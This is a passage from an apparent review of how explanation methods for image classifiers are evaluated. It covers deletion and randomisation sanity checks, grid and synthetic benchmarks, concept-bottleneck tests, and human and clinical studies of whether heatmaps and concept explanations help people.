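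FaCT's contributions still need some checking. They add up to the logit in every image, so a reconstruction test of the sum would always give a perfect score. An arbitrary method that divided each logit equally among the active concepts would also score perfectly. If importances are fixed for a class, as in SURF, comparing many images can expose a wrong division, because the same weights have to work for all of them. FaCT's weights change from image to image, so that check is not available. Deletion can distinguish FaCT's division from the equal one, because it measures what happens when a concept is absent.

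Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran the test on eight images from each of 50 random ImageNet classes, using versions of FaCT based on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. They deleted concepts in the order given by FaCT's contributions, Sobol indices or saliency (the gradient alone). All three rankings used the same concepts from the same layer, so differences in the concepts themselves could not affect the comparison. The logit and the overall accuracy fell more steeply with FaCT's ranking than with the other two, and the difference was largest in the earlier layers.

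However, the two rankings used for comparison are fairly weak baselines. Saliency ignores the amount of a concept, which is why it put the mane first in the example above. Sobol indices do not distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, and removing evidence against the class raises the logit. The researchers also had to estimate the indices from 4 sampling designs instead of CRAFT's 32, despite having thousands more concepts. Gradient times amount, or the effect of removing each concept separately, would have been a stronger baseline. The experiment is good evidence that FaCT's contributions are better than the measures earlier methods used, but not that they are the best available.

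The objection about the baseline is much weaker for FaCT than for other methods. Only a few of FaCT's thousands of concepts are active in any grid cell, and all the others are exactly zero, so zero is the value a concept normally has when the model does not detect it. Deletion also acts on the numbers from which the model computes its prediction, so no part of the original activations reaches the prediction without going through the concepts.

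For some concepts, though, zero is not a normal value. In the earlier layers, accuracy collapsed after the researchers deleted just a few concepts that are active in every image. The model had never run without these concepts, so deleting them creates the kind of unnatural state that Kumar and Ahuja warn about. When the researchers repeated the test without deleting them, accuracy no longer collapsed suddenly, but FaCT's ranking still did better than the other two. The second experiment is therefore more convincing.

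The problem of unfamiliar activations does not disappear entirely, because deleting a concept leaves its place empty. In an ordinary image, another concept would be active instead. After many deletions, a cell may have only two or three active concepts where the model normally has 16 or 32. The later layers are nonlinear and their weights change with the input, so their response to such a cell may reveal little about how they respond to real images. The start of the deletion curve, where most concepts are still in place, is therefore more reliable than the end.

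## Tests in which the right answer is known

Deletion and reconstruction tests depend on how a trained network reacts, and nobody knows in advance how it should react. Researchers can get around this by scrambling the network's weights, cutting its connections to part of the image or planting the evidence for a class. They then know something about what a correct explanation must look like, though how much they know depends on the test. After scrambling the weights, they know only that an explanation should change, but after cutting connections, they know where a map must be blank.

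### Random weights and random labels

An edge detector is a program that marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that its output can look like a convincing heatmap, although it uses only the image and so cannot explain anything about a network. They designed two tests to check whether published methods had the same fault.

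In the first test, the researchers draw a map for the trained network, then replace its weights with random ones one layer at a time, from last to first, redrawing the map after each layer. In the second, they shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

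In the zebra network, replacing the class weights of 3 and 1 with −1 and 2 changes the class map from (12, 0 / 2, 2) to (−4, 0 / 4, 4). An edge detector's output would stay the same. The concept map for stripes, (4, 0 / 0, 0), would also stay the same, as it should, because it does not depend on the class weights. A concept map needs to change only when the randomisation reaches the layers that produce the concept score.

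Adebayo and colleagues applied the first test in 17 steps to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They applied both tests to small networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They reported that Grad-CAM passed, because its maps changed with the weights and became more fragmented after training on shuffled labels.

Guided backpropagation failed the test because its maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. This method traces the gradient of the class score back to the pixels but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed.

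Grad-CAM did not clearly pass by every measure. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches in two pictures. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 changed about as little as those of the two methods that failed. Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, passed or failed depending on whether the comparison included the sign of the values in the maps. After several steps, their maps still showed the outline of a bird, although the rank correlation with the original signed maps had fallen to zero almost immediately.

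A pass shows that a map depends in some way on what the network learned, but not that the map is right. If someone turned every Grad-CAM map upside down, the upside-down maps would change exactly as much as the originals, so they would pass too.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

Failing the test is not conclusive either. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. Even a random network may respond mainly to the digit, so similar maps for the random and the trained network could both be correct. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have the same problem.

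They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network must use parts of the image that a random one would not. In one task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from a fixed group of five classes that included espresso, so the network had to ignore the baboon. A ResNet18 reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples shown, guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for this network, but marked both photographs for a random network and for one not trained on the task.

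Guided backpropagation therefore passed, as did the ordinary gradient. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the earlier failure may be due more to the tasks than to the method, and that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods. They based this on example maps, which they judged by eye, and they did not test Grad-CAM.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) blurred the regions that each method ranked highest in 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how far the prediction fell in three networks. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did much better than the gradient methods, although guided backpropagation had done worse than those methods in the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues give two explanations for this conflict.

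One is that the randomisation test rewards noise. For two patches with variances *σ*²_A and *σ*²_B and covariance *σ*_AB, one factor of the SSIM is

(2*σ*_AB + *C*) / (*σ*²_A + *σ*²_B + *C*),

where *C* is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and *C* is 0.01, identical patches give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0.005. A method that returned fresh random noise for every network would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks vary so erratically from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage.

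The other explanation is that randomising a network from the top leaves much of it intact. If the early layers do not respond to a lake in the background, no change to the later layers can make the lake relevant, so a faithful map will leave it blank before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to stay influential. If one activation is ten times as large as another and both get random weights from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the smaller one has the larger effect only about 6% of the time.

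Skip connections also help a ResNet's output stay the same when a layer is randomised, because they copy activations past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class logits still correlated strongly with the original ones. A faithful map should therefore hardly change. Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should respond to the weights, but they recommend using the randomisation test only as a pass-or-fail check, not to rank the methods that pass.

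### Revised randomisation tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Their smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image, which removes much of the noise that improves a method's SSIM result, and randomises the network from the first layer upwards. Gradient methods did worse on this version. The largest SSIM gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18.

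Their efficient version does not compare two maps directly. It randomises the whole network at once and computes

score = (*ξ*′ − *ξ*) / *ξ*,

where *ξ* and *ξ*′ are the entropy of the map's values before and after. Entropy is low when most values fall into a few narrow ranges and high when they spread evenly over many. If it rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. The reasoning is that a random network has nothing orderly to explain, so its map should lose structure. An edge detector would score 0.

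Every method's maps changed at least somewhat when the network did, so all the methods passed, including guided backpropagation. The efficient version of the test ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient methods, reversing the original result. No method was best on every dataset and network, and in some settings Grad-CAM ranked slightly below random maps.

Hedström and colleagues also checked whether the tests' results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest score was 0.74. One of the two revised versions beat the original in each of the 16 settings, though often by less than the uncertainty in the scores. The original version is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, randomises a transformer starting from its deepest layers and reports the drop in correlation as evidence that its maps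 show what the model sees. Binder and colleagues' argument implies that a large drop supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights.

### Grids with disconnected images

Another approach controls which parts of the image can affect the output. It builds on the grid pointing game (GridPG), which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2021. GridPG places photographs of different classes in a grid and uses the energy pointing game (EPG) to score the map for one class, with that class's photograph as the marked region. In a 2×2 grid, a perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25.

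Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, computed 2,000 attribution maps per method for 2×2 grids of photographs, each of which the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. They point out that GridPG does not guarantee a right answer, because every photograph in the grid can influence every class score. If a grid contains two breeds of dog, features of one may raise the logit of the other, so a map that marks both dogs could be correct.

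Their own test, DiFull, removes this possibility. It runs the four photographs through the convolutional layers separately and gives each one its own classification head. The other three photographs cannot affect that head's score, so any positive value on them is an error. The top left and bottom right photographs show the same class, which tests whether a method marks only what the network used or anything that resembles the class.

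Suppose each photograph fills one cell and two of them show zebras, so the stripes channel is (4, 0 / 0, 4). The head for the top left photograph multiplies that cell's activation by 3 and the others by 0.

| | Map | EPG |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the logit | 3, 0 / 0, 0 | |
| Grad-CAM: average gradient (0.75) × activation | 3, 0 / 0, 3 | 0.5 |
| HiResCAM: gradient × activation in each cell | 12, 0 / 0, 0 | 1 |

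Grad-CAM assigns half of its total attribution to a zebra that had no influence. Rao and colleagues found this error in two standard classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet18. At the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM all did worse on DiFull than on GridPG, because they use one weight per channel and so assigned attribution to both copies of the class. Layer-CAM, which does not average the gradient, avoided the error. So did gradient times input, which amounts to HiResCAM at that layer.

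The gradient methods' near-perfect DiFull scores are to be expected, since the gradient for a disconnected photograph is zero by construction. On GridPG, the same methods assigned positive values to pixels outside the correct photograph almost as often as to pixels inside it. But integrated gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM when all three explained only the last layer. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over pixel-level methods therefore came from having an easier task, since it skips the part of the network that turns pixels into late activations.

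A follow-up study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), found the same pattern in seven networks, with Grad-CAM locating the right photograph well only near the last layer. LRP did well at every depth, but its results depended heavily on the chosen propagation rules. Some of these rules favour positive contributions, which helps on a score that ignores negative ones.

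DiFull can show that a value is wrong, but not that the others are right. A map that marked only one corner of the correct photograph would score 1, even if the network had used only the animal in the middle.

### Planted objects and removable parts

Researchers can test what happens inside a single scene by adding an object whose importance they know. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) introduced BAM, a dataset of scenes with and without an added object. The paper compared how a network trained to recognise the scene, not the object, responded to the two versions of each image. Removing the object raised the network's confidence in 86.7% of the images it had classified correctly and left it roughly unchanged in the others.

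The object was therefore less important to this network than the part of the scene it covered. A correct method should give the object lower values than it gives the same area without the object. BAM provides only this relative answer and does not establish how low the object's values should be. But removing the object reveals real scenery instead of a grey patch, so the comparison avoids the doubts about infilling that affect ordinary deletion tests.

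A question about an image can also determine which part of the image a network needs to answer it. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) built the benchmark in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with questions about the objects in them. If the question is about the colour of a small cube, a network that answers correctly should have used the cube, and the explanation map should mark it. Another question about the same scene can have a different correct map, so a method that always marks conspicuous objects will fail. Arras and colleagues compared ten methods, and some of their results contradicted earlier comparisons.

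This reasoning assumes that the network has no other way to find the answer. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) addresses such shortcuts by controlling the reasoning as well as the objects. Suppose the correct class depends on an animal in most images, but on a coloured mark whenever one is present. If a network has learned this rule, its map should highlight the mark instead of the animal when the mark is present. The paper tested existing methods on seven simplified tasks with known reasoning and found significant shortcomings, especially where the reasoning was complex.

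*FunnyBirds* (2023) tests explanations on parts of objects rather than whole objects. It contains 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. Because a computer draws the birds, researchers know exactly which pixels belong to each part and can remove a beak without leaving a hole or a blurred patch. Every species has all five parts, so removing one never turns a bird into a valid member of another species.

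This design makes it much easier to interpret tests that remove parts. If deleting the beak lowers the class score more than deleting the tail does, an explanation should rank the beak higher. The correct ranking still comes from the network's response rather than directly from the drawing program. For example, two species may differ in both beak and tail, but a network that recognises them by the beak alone would be unaffected by the loss of the tail.

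### Concepts in artificial images

The artificial shapes that Lucieri and colleagues used to test concept localisation come from their Simple Concept DataBase (SCDB). It has 7,500 images for training and testing the classifier and another 6,000 for training the concept classifiers. Skin lesions inspired the design: a large shape stands for the lesion, and small, partly transparent shapes inside it stand for signs of disease. An image belongs to the first class if it contains one of these combinations:

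- a hexagon and a star
- an ellipse and a star
- a triangle, an ellipse and a "starmarker".

Three other combinations define the second class: a pentagon and a tripod, a star and a tripod, or a rectangle, a star and a starmarker. The dataset's mask for each small shape is the smallest circle that encloses it.

Lucieri and colleagues scored each concept map by comparing its brightest 2% of pixels with the mask. Occlusion maps covered an average of 68% of the masked area, while the two gradient versions covered 38% and 36%. For most of the concepts that determine the class, occlusion maps covered more than 80%. The best intersection over union (IoU) was only 26%, partly because the scoring always keeps 2% of the pixels. If a circle fills 1% of the image, even an ideal map has an IoU of 50%.

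SE-ResNeXt-50, the most complex of the three networks, produced the best localisation maps, but the concept classifiers were right 72.8% of the time in that network, compared with 85.7% in VGG16, the simplest. These accuracies do not support Lucieri and colleagues' conclusion that SE-ResNeXt-50 represented the concepts most accurately.

SCDB includes masks, so it is also useful for testing CAVs. *E-TCAV* (2026) uses it because the masks let researchers define a concept by its exact area instead of a whole image. A related dataset in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) makes the shapes at different positions independent. In its simplest form, a triangle on the left gives no information about the shape on the right. If the score for the left-hand shape changes when only the right-hand shape changes, the model must be using evidence from the wrong place.

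### Swapping one attribute of a bird

Concept bottleneck models can learn to infer a bird's attributes from its species instead of detecting them in the image. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with realistic generated images of familiar birds with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A model that infers crown colour from the species will predict blue instead of yellow.

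When asked for a blue jay with an attribute that the species lacks, image generators often draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generate two pictures together from the same random noise, one of the blue jay and one of a bird that naturally has the new attribute. At each step, the generator predicts which noise to remove from each picture. The method averages the two predictions where they are similar and keeps them separate elsewhere. It gradually reduces this averaging, and the researchers discard the picture of the second bird at the end.

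The team started with 33 species and 45 attributes. For each suitable species-attribute pair, they generated 500 images and kept the 50 in which another model recognised the new attribute most confidently. People then checked samples, and the team removed unreliable attributes and pairs. The final dataset has 38,400 images covering 768 pairs and 32 attributes.

Bader and colleagues used the 17 attributes that both datasets share to test CBMs trained on the photographs in CUB. The table gives some of the results as percentages, and the last column is the average of the two before it.

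| | Accuracy on CUB | Reports the new attribute | Does not report the old one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, parts trained independently | 95.9 | 40.8 | 51.6 | 46 |
| CBM, parts trained jointly | 96.1 | 34.3 | 54.0 | 44 |
| CBM, separate model for each concept | 78.3 | 0.4 | 100 | 50 |
| Concept embedding model | 77.9 | 45.7 | 87.2 | 66 |
| People | 79.4 | 94.0 | 96.8 | 95 |

The first two models were about 96% accurate on ordinary photographs but missed most of the new attributes and still reported the old attribute in almost half of the images. This fits the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, in which a network predicted most body, wing and tail concepts from the bird's head. The figure for people on CUB instead measures how often the annotations of individual photographs agree with the labels that CBM researchers assign to a whole species.

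Bader and colleagues emphasise that every CBM they tested detected the new attribute less often than the 50% expected from coin flips. That comparison is slightly misleading, because a model that always answers "no" scores 0% on new attributes and 100% on old ones, and the separate-concept model nearly does this. When the two columns are averaged, coin flips, constant "yes" and constant "no" all score 50%. By this measure, the concept embedding model has some ability to detect the change, though far less than people have.

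CLIP and similar models, which many newer concept bottleneck models use to score concepts, had to choose among all the options for an attribute. Random guessing would be right 9.3% of the time. The best model chose the new attribute in 46.8% of images, while people chose it in 92.4%. CLIP and two similar models also chose the old attribute two to three times as often as chance would predict.

Some of the CBMs' errors may occur because the generated pictures differ from the photographs used in training. Bader and colleagues reduced this risk by using only species that a CUB-trained classifier recognised in all 20 generated test pictures. A more direct control would compare each altered bird with an unaltered one from the same generator. SUB also tests only the concept scores, so a model could score the yellow crown correctly while the crown's map is misplaced or its contribution is incorrect.

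### Planting a concept's contribution

It is harder to build a test in which a concept's contribution is known than one in which its location is known. Recent synthetic benchmarks control the rule that links concepts to classes. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) lets researchers generate datasets for concept bottleneck models (CBMs) and vary the concepts, the type of data and the quality of the annotations. This helps them tell whether a failure comes from the model's design or its data.

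*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) specifies the reasons for each label in a set of synthetic images. The images combine 16 abstract patterns at random positions and sizes, and belong to three classes with two rules each. Every image satisfies exactly one rule, so the paper uses 300 images with known concepts to check whether its method, FLUENT, selects the rule that produced the label.

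A network may learn a different rule from the one that defines the classes. In SCDB, a tripod can appear in the first class only if the image has no star and no pentagon, so a tripod alone is strong evidence for the second class. A network could rely mainly on tripods and still classify many images correctly, although no rule uses a tripod alone.

Even a network that follows the rule perfectly can divide the score in different ways. Suppose an image belongs to a class only if concepts *a* and *b* are both present, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. These two logits are positive in exactly that case:

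*y*₁ = 2*a* + 2*b* − 3,

*y*₂ = *a* + 3*b* − 3.5.

When both concepts are present, they contribute 2 and 2 in the first network but 1 and 3 in the second. A benchmark based only on the rule could not show which explanation was correct for which network.

To plant a contribution, researchers therefore need control over the network as well as the images. Kumar and Ahuja had this control when they tested SURF, because they took their perfect explanation from the network's final layer and then randomised its importances. A CBM with a linear head also has known contributions, but only from its concept scores onwards. In earlier layers of an ordinary network, researchers would first have to choose a definition of a contribution.

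### Whether the results carry over to natural images

An error with a known cause is the easiest result to generalise. Grad-CAM marked disconnected photographs in DiFull and the unusable strip in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' altered VGG16, both times because it gives every position in a channel the same weight. Both experiments used natural or realistic pictures, and Rao and colleagues found similar results on CIFAR-10. The error should therefore appear in other networks that treat positions differently from one another.

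Grad-CAM does not necessarily make this error in every network. At the last layer of an ordinary ResNet, the gradient is the same at every position, so averaging it changes nothing. The gradients differ between positions in DiFull because it replaces pooling over the whole grid with separate pooling for each photograph. Its result for Grad-CAM therefore applies to the altered ResNet18 but not to the last layer of the original.

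Rankings of methods carry over less reliably. Hedström and colleagues found that they changed between MNIST and ImageNet, and even between two networks on ImageNet. Guided backpropagation has failed the original randomisation test, passed on Yona and Greenfeld's artificial tasks, and beaten gradient methods in Binder and colleagues' occlusion test on natural photographs. These tests measure different things, so the use of artificial images does not fully explain the disagreement. The disagreement is still a good reason not to choose a method for photographs by its rank on a synthetic benchmark.

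Lucieri and colleagues applied the same concept-mapping methods to both SCDB and photographs of faces. On the faces, the occlusion version again looked better. It found bald areas that the gradient version consistently missed, and the gradient version often marked the cheeks as well as the lips for "lipstick". However, the face dataset had no masks, so they could only compare the maps by eye.

Scores can also be much higher on artificial images. In Yan and colleagues' tests, the best rival to EA-CBM placed its peaks near the right part far more often on FunnyBirds than on CUB. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* suggests treating results on simulated tasks as a rough, optimistic upper bound on a method's performance in more complicated settings. The bird scores are consistent with this, although the two datasets also differ in the size and number of parts.

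## Studies of people using the explanations

An explanation could pass all the tests described so far and still be useless to its reader, so some researchers also test explanations on people. They may ask people which explanation they prefer or trust, or ask them to interpret one, for example by naming the concept that a group of images has in common. The most demanding studies measure whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do with a new image or notice when the model is wrong.

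Only the studies of prediction and error-finding directly measure how people use the explanations. A person may prefer a heatmap because it highlights the areas they would have chosen, or recognise "stripes" at once without learning that the network gives stripes a weight of 0. People also misjudge their own understanding. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), describes a study of 27 ophthalmologists whose actual understanding of explanations often differed from how well they thought they understood them.

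None of these designs measures faithfulness. With the network that recognises zebras by the lawn, a program that always highlighted the bottom half of the photograph would draw people's attention to the grass and help them predict the network's answers without ever examining the network. A faithful map may also not help anyone notice a mistake if the network used the right part of a bird but chose the wrong species.

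### Recognising a concept

Grobrügge and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the concepts that HU-MCD, ACE and MCD discover. Each of 41 participants saw 15 ImageNet photographs, five per method, with one region highlighted. They matched the region to one of five concepts from the same class, each represented by ten examples, and could pick up to three if unsure. The last column of the table counts only the recognisable concepts that participants described differently from the others in the same question.

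| Method | Correct matches | Recognisable concepts | Recognisable and distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 61.0% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 37.8% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 38.4% |

Participants recognised half of MCD's concepts but usually failed to match them, because many concepts for the same class looked alike. Asking only whether a concept is recognisable would have hidden this problem.

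Grobrügge and colleagues call the share of correct matches "prediction accuracy", but participants predicted which concept a region belonged to, not the classifier's output. HU-MCD takes its regions from a program trained on outlines that people drew, so its regions probably resemble things people already have names for.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate concepts from 1 to 5 for how interpretable and consistent they were. The study covered 200 FaCT concepts, half from an early layer and half from a late one, and 60 individual channels for comparison. Volunteers saw the ten images that activated each concept most and rated the FaCT concepts much higher than the channels.

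Each FaCT concept came in two versions, with and without heatmaps of the pixels that activated it, and no volunteer saw both versions of the same concept. The heatmaps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about 0.5 points on average, and the rating for upward-facing curves by 2.5 points. Without heatmaps, people may not notice that ten photographs of different objects all contain the same curve.

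The true gain may be smaller than 0.5 because the plotted results cover only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without the maps. With 38 volunteers in ten groups, only about four people rated each version, so some concepts probably got low ratings by chance. Another group would tend to rate those concepts higher even without maps.

A good map should lower the rating when it rules out a concept that the images seem to share. For example, the instructions included a set of images that seemed to share the colour black, but the maps ruled this out because they did not cover the whole black area.

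### How many concepts people can use

Longer explanations can be more complete, but they give people more to read. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 paid participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each of ten photographs, participants ticked the concepts present from a list of 8, 16 or 32 and guessed which of four scene types a classifier had predicted. As they ticked concepts, the page updated each scene type's score, a weighted sum of the concepts. Another group saw example images of each scene type instead of concepts.

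| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Present concepts recognised | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | | 60.0% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so all the explanations contained useful information. But the concept lists hardly did better than the examples, which took less time. The differences are also small compared with the variation between participants, whose scores had standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points.

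For the concept groups, the last column is based on the class that scored highest given the concepts each person ticked, not on the participants' own guesses. The researchers used only photographs for which the correct concepts led to the classifier's prediction, so a person who ticked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. The errors therefore came from people missing concepts or seeing ones that were not there.

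Participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and could see how often each size explained the model correctly. 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend keeping explanations below 32 concepts. This limit reflects participants' preferences more than a sudden drop in performance, since recognition had already fallen by more than ten points between 8 and 16 concepts.

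A method with thousands of concepts, such as FaCT, can meet this limit only by showing a selection of them, and the contributions shown then no longer add up to the logit.

### Predicting the model

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heatmaps teach people how a classifier behaves. They recruited 1,150 people through Mechanical Turk and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones. They saw heatmaps only while studying, because a heatmap shown with a new image could have given away the answer if it merely encoded the predicted class.

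In the first task, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second classifier separated two plant families by their leaves, which non-experts find difficult. The third had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, and the researchers chose images so that it was wrong on half of them. One group in each task saw no maps, and a control group saw maps, made without the classifier, that marked eye-catching areas.

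The utility score is a group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without maps, combined over the three sessions. The table lists scores for some of the methods. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image.

| Map during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
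| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the biased classifier. By the last session, participants who had trained with it correctly predicted 84.1% of the outputs, compared with 62.9% for those without maps. The gradient method made no significant difference with that classifier but was among the best for leaves. None of the six methods helped with the foxes.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail when people need to know what feature the classifier uses, not just where it is. They found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. But this comparison rests on only three pairs of classes, which also differed in other ways. For example, the husky classifier used a rule that people can put into words, while the fox classifier may not have used such a rule.

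If the missing information was the problem, concept explanations should help people with the fox images. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with 465 participants. Its method finds the few channels whose contributions are enough to reproduce a prediction, then blurs parts of the image to find the region each channel depends on. Participants who trained with this method predicted the classifier's decisions significantly better than those who had ACE or CRAFT, both for huskies and wolves and for otters and beavers.

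With the foxes, however, none of the explanation methods improved on giving participants no explanation. Participants without explanations averaged 86%, and those with ACE averaged 80%. In the study by Colin and colleagues, the group without maps had averaged only 60% on foxes, so Geng and colleagues' participants had much less room to improve. Their result neither supports nor refutes the idea that people need to know what the classifier detects.

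ACE's utility was also close to 1 in the other two tasks, at 1.01 and 0.96. Concept explanations, like heatmaps, can evidently fail to teach people anything about the model. Grad-CAM's utility for huskies in the earlier study was much higher, at 1.34, but the two studies used different participants and images, so their scores do not establish that heatmaps are more useful than concept explanations.

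### Telling correct predictions from incorrect ones

People who rely on a classifier's advice also need to know when to reject it. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help with this in 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk participants each. It compared Grad-CAM with BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small image regions, and with two classifiers that compare parts of an image with stored examples. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

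In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction seemed correct. For bird photographs with Grad-CAM maps, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. The results for the other methods were similar, and participants believed more than half of the incorrect predictions in every case.

In the other task, participants saw the explanations for four possible classes and chose the class they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. When asked instead which class the classifier had predicted, participants were right in 53.6% of the cases where the classifier was wrong. Participants could therefore infer something from the maps about what the classifier had chosen,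 but almost nothing about whether the choice was correct.

*HIVE* had no comparison group without explanations, because people who saw neither explanations nor class names would have had no basis for their answers. Its results for the example-based classifiers are also open to dispute, because *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that the study hid some of the values these models use and did not follow their actual decision process. This objection does not affect the Grad-CAM results.

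Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2% more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate in high-risk ones. After seeing their own results, they lowered their ratings of how well they understood the method from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5.

Better-placed maps may not solve the problem. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) found that, at three sites, a heatmap's overlap with the region marked by experts was not reliable evidence of a correct diagnosis. The study did not test radiologists, but its finding suggests that they could not safely use a map's position to decide whether to trust the classifier.

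### What doctors prefer and how well they perform

Doctors disagree about whether concept explanations are easier to use than heatmaps. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) showed five experienced gastroenterologists several explanations of the same classifier. Three were positive about Grad-CAM heatmaps and three about TCAV scores, but only two were positive about the concept maps from concept relevance propagation. Several thought these maps contained too much information for clinical use.

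One of the five participants preferred Grad-CAM, one preferred a table of concepts and typical images, and one would choose between Grad-CAM and concept maps depending on the purpose. Another wanted a combination, and the last wanted no explanations during procedures. Because the study had only five participants and did not measure diagnostic performance, it cannot show which type of explanation works better. It is good evidence against assuming that doctors will find concepts easier.

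Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies involving 861 clinicians and found that clinicians in two of them preferred concept explanations to gradient-based heatmaps for clinical relevance. They also concluded that concept- and example-based explanations improved both opinions and performance in several studies, while the benefits of heatmaps were mostly in how clinicians perceived them. The comparison is uneven, because 37 of the studies used heatmaps or similar methods and only six used concepts. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as high in 31 studies and low in only eight.

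In the review's low-risk study of concept explanations, 46 clinicians assessed an ultrasound system and found its outlines of anatomy useful in 72.4% of cases. This figure reflects the clinicians' opinion and doesn't measure whether the outlines improved diagnosis.

Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions or accuracy, the review counts 23 as positive, six as mixed, four as showing no effect and one as negative. Some of the positive results come from the AI's advice and not from the explanation. For example, 35 neurosurgeons raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5%, not a significant further improvement, but the review still counts the study as positive.

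Other results were null or negative. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps during real cases and did not change their diagnoses. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations were harder to understand, did not affect trust and lowered diagnostic accuracy. Seven radiologists in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) complained that heatmaps of a muscle disease were too broad and generic. Five fully distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it.

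### Adding a map to a list of concepts

Doctors tend to like explanations that combine words and locations. In a survey by Wagner and Schlippe (2026), *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, 33 physicians rated a written report with a box on the image above the other explanations for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. But half of the participants trusted false diagnoses, so the high ratings don't show that the explanations protected them from errors.

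A poor map can also make a concept less convincing. *LLEXICORP* (2025) describes concepts in words and highlights them in the image, but its users agreed with the highlighted areas in only 61% of cases. When they accepted both the described pattern and the highlighted area, they found the explanation useful 89% of the time. These answers measure perceived usefulness, and someone who likes an explanation may agree with every question about it.

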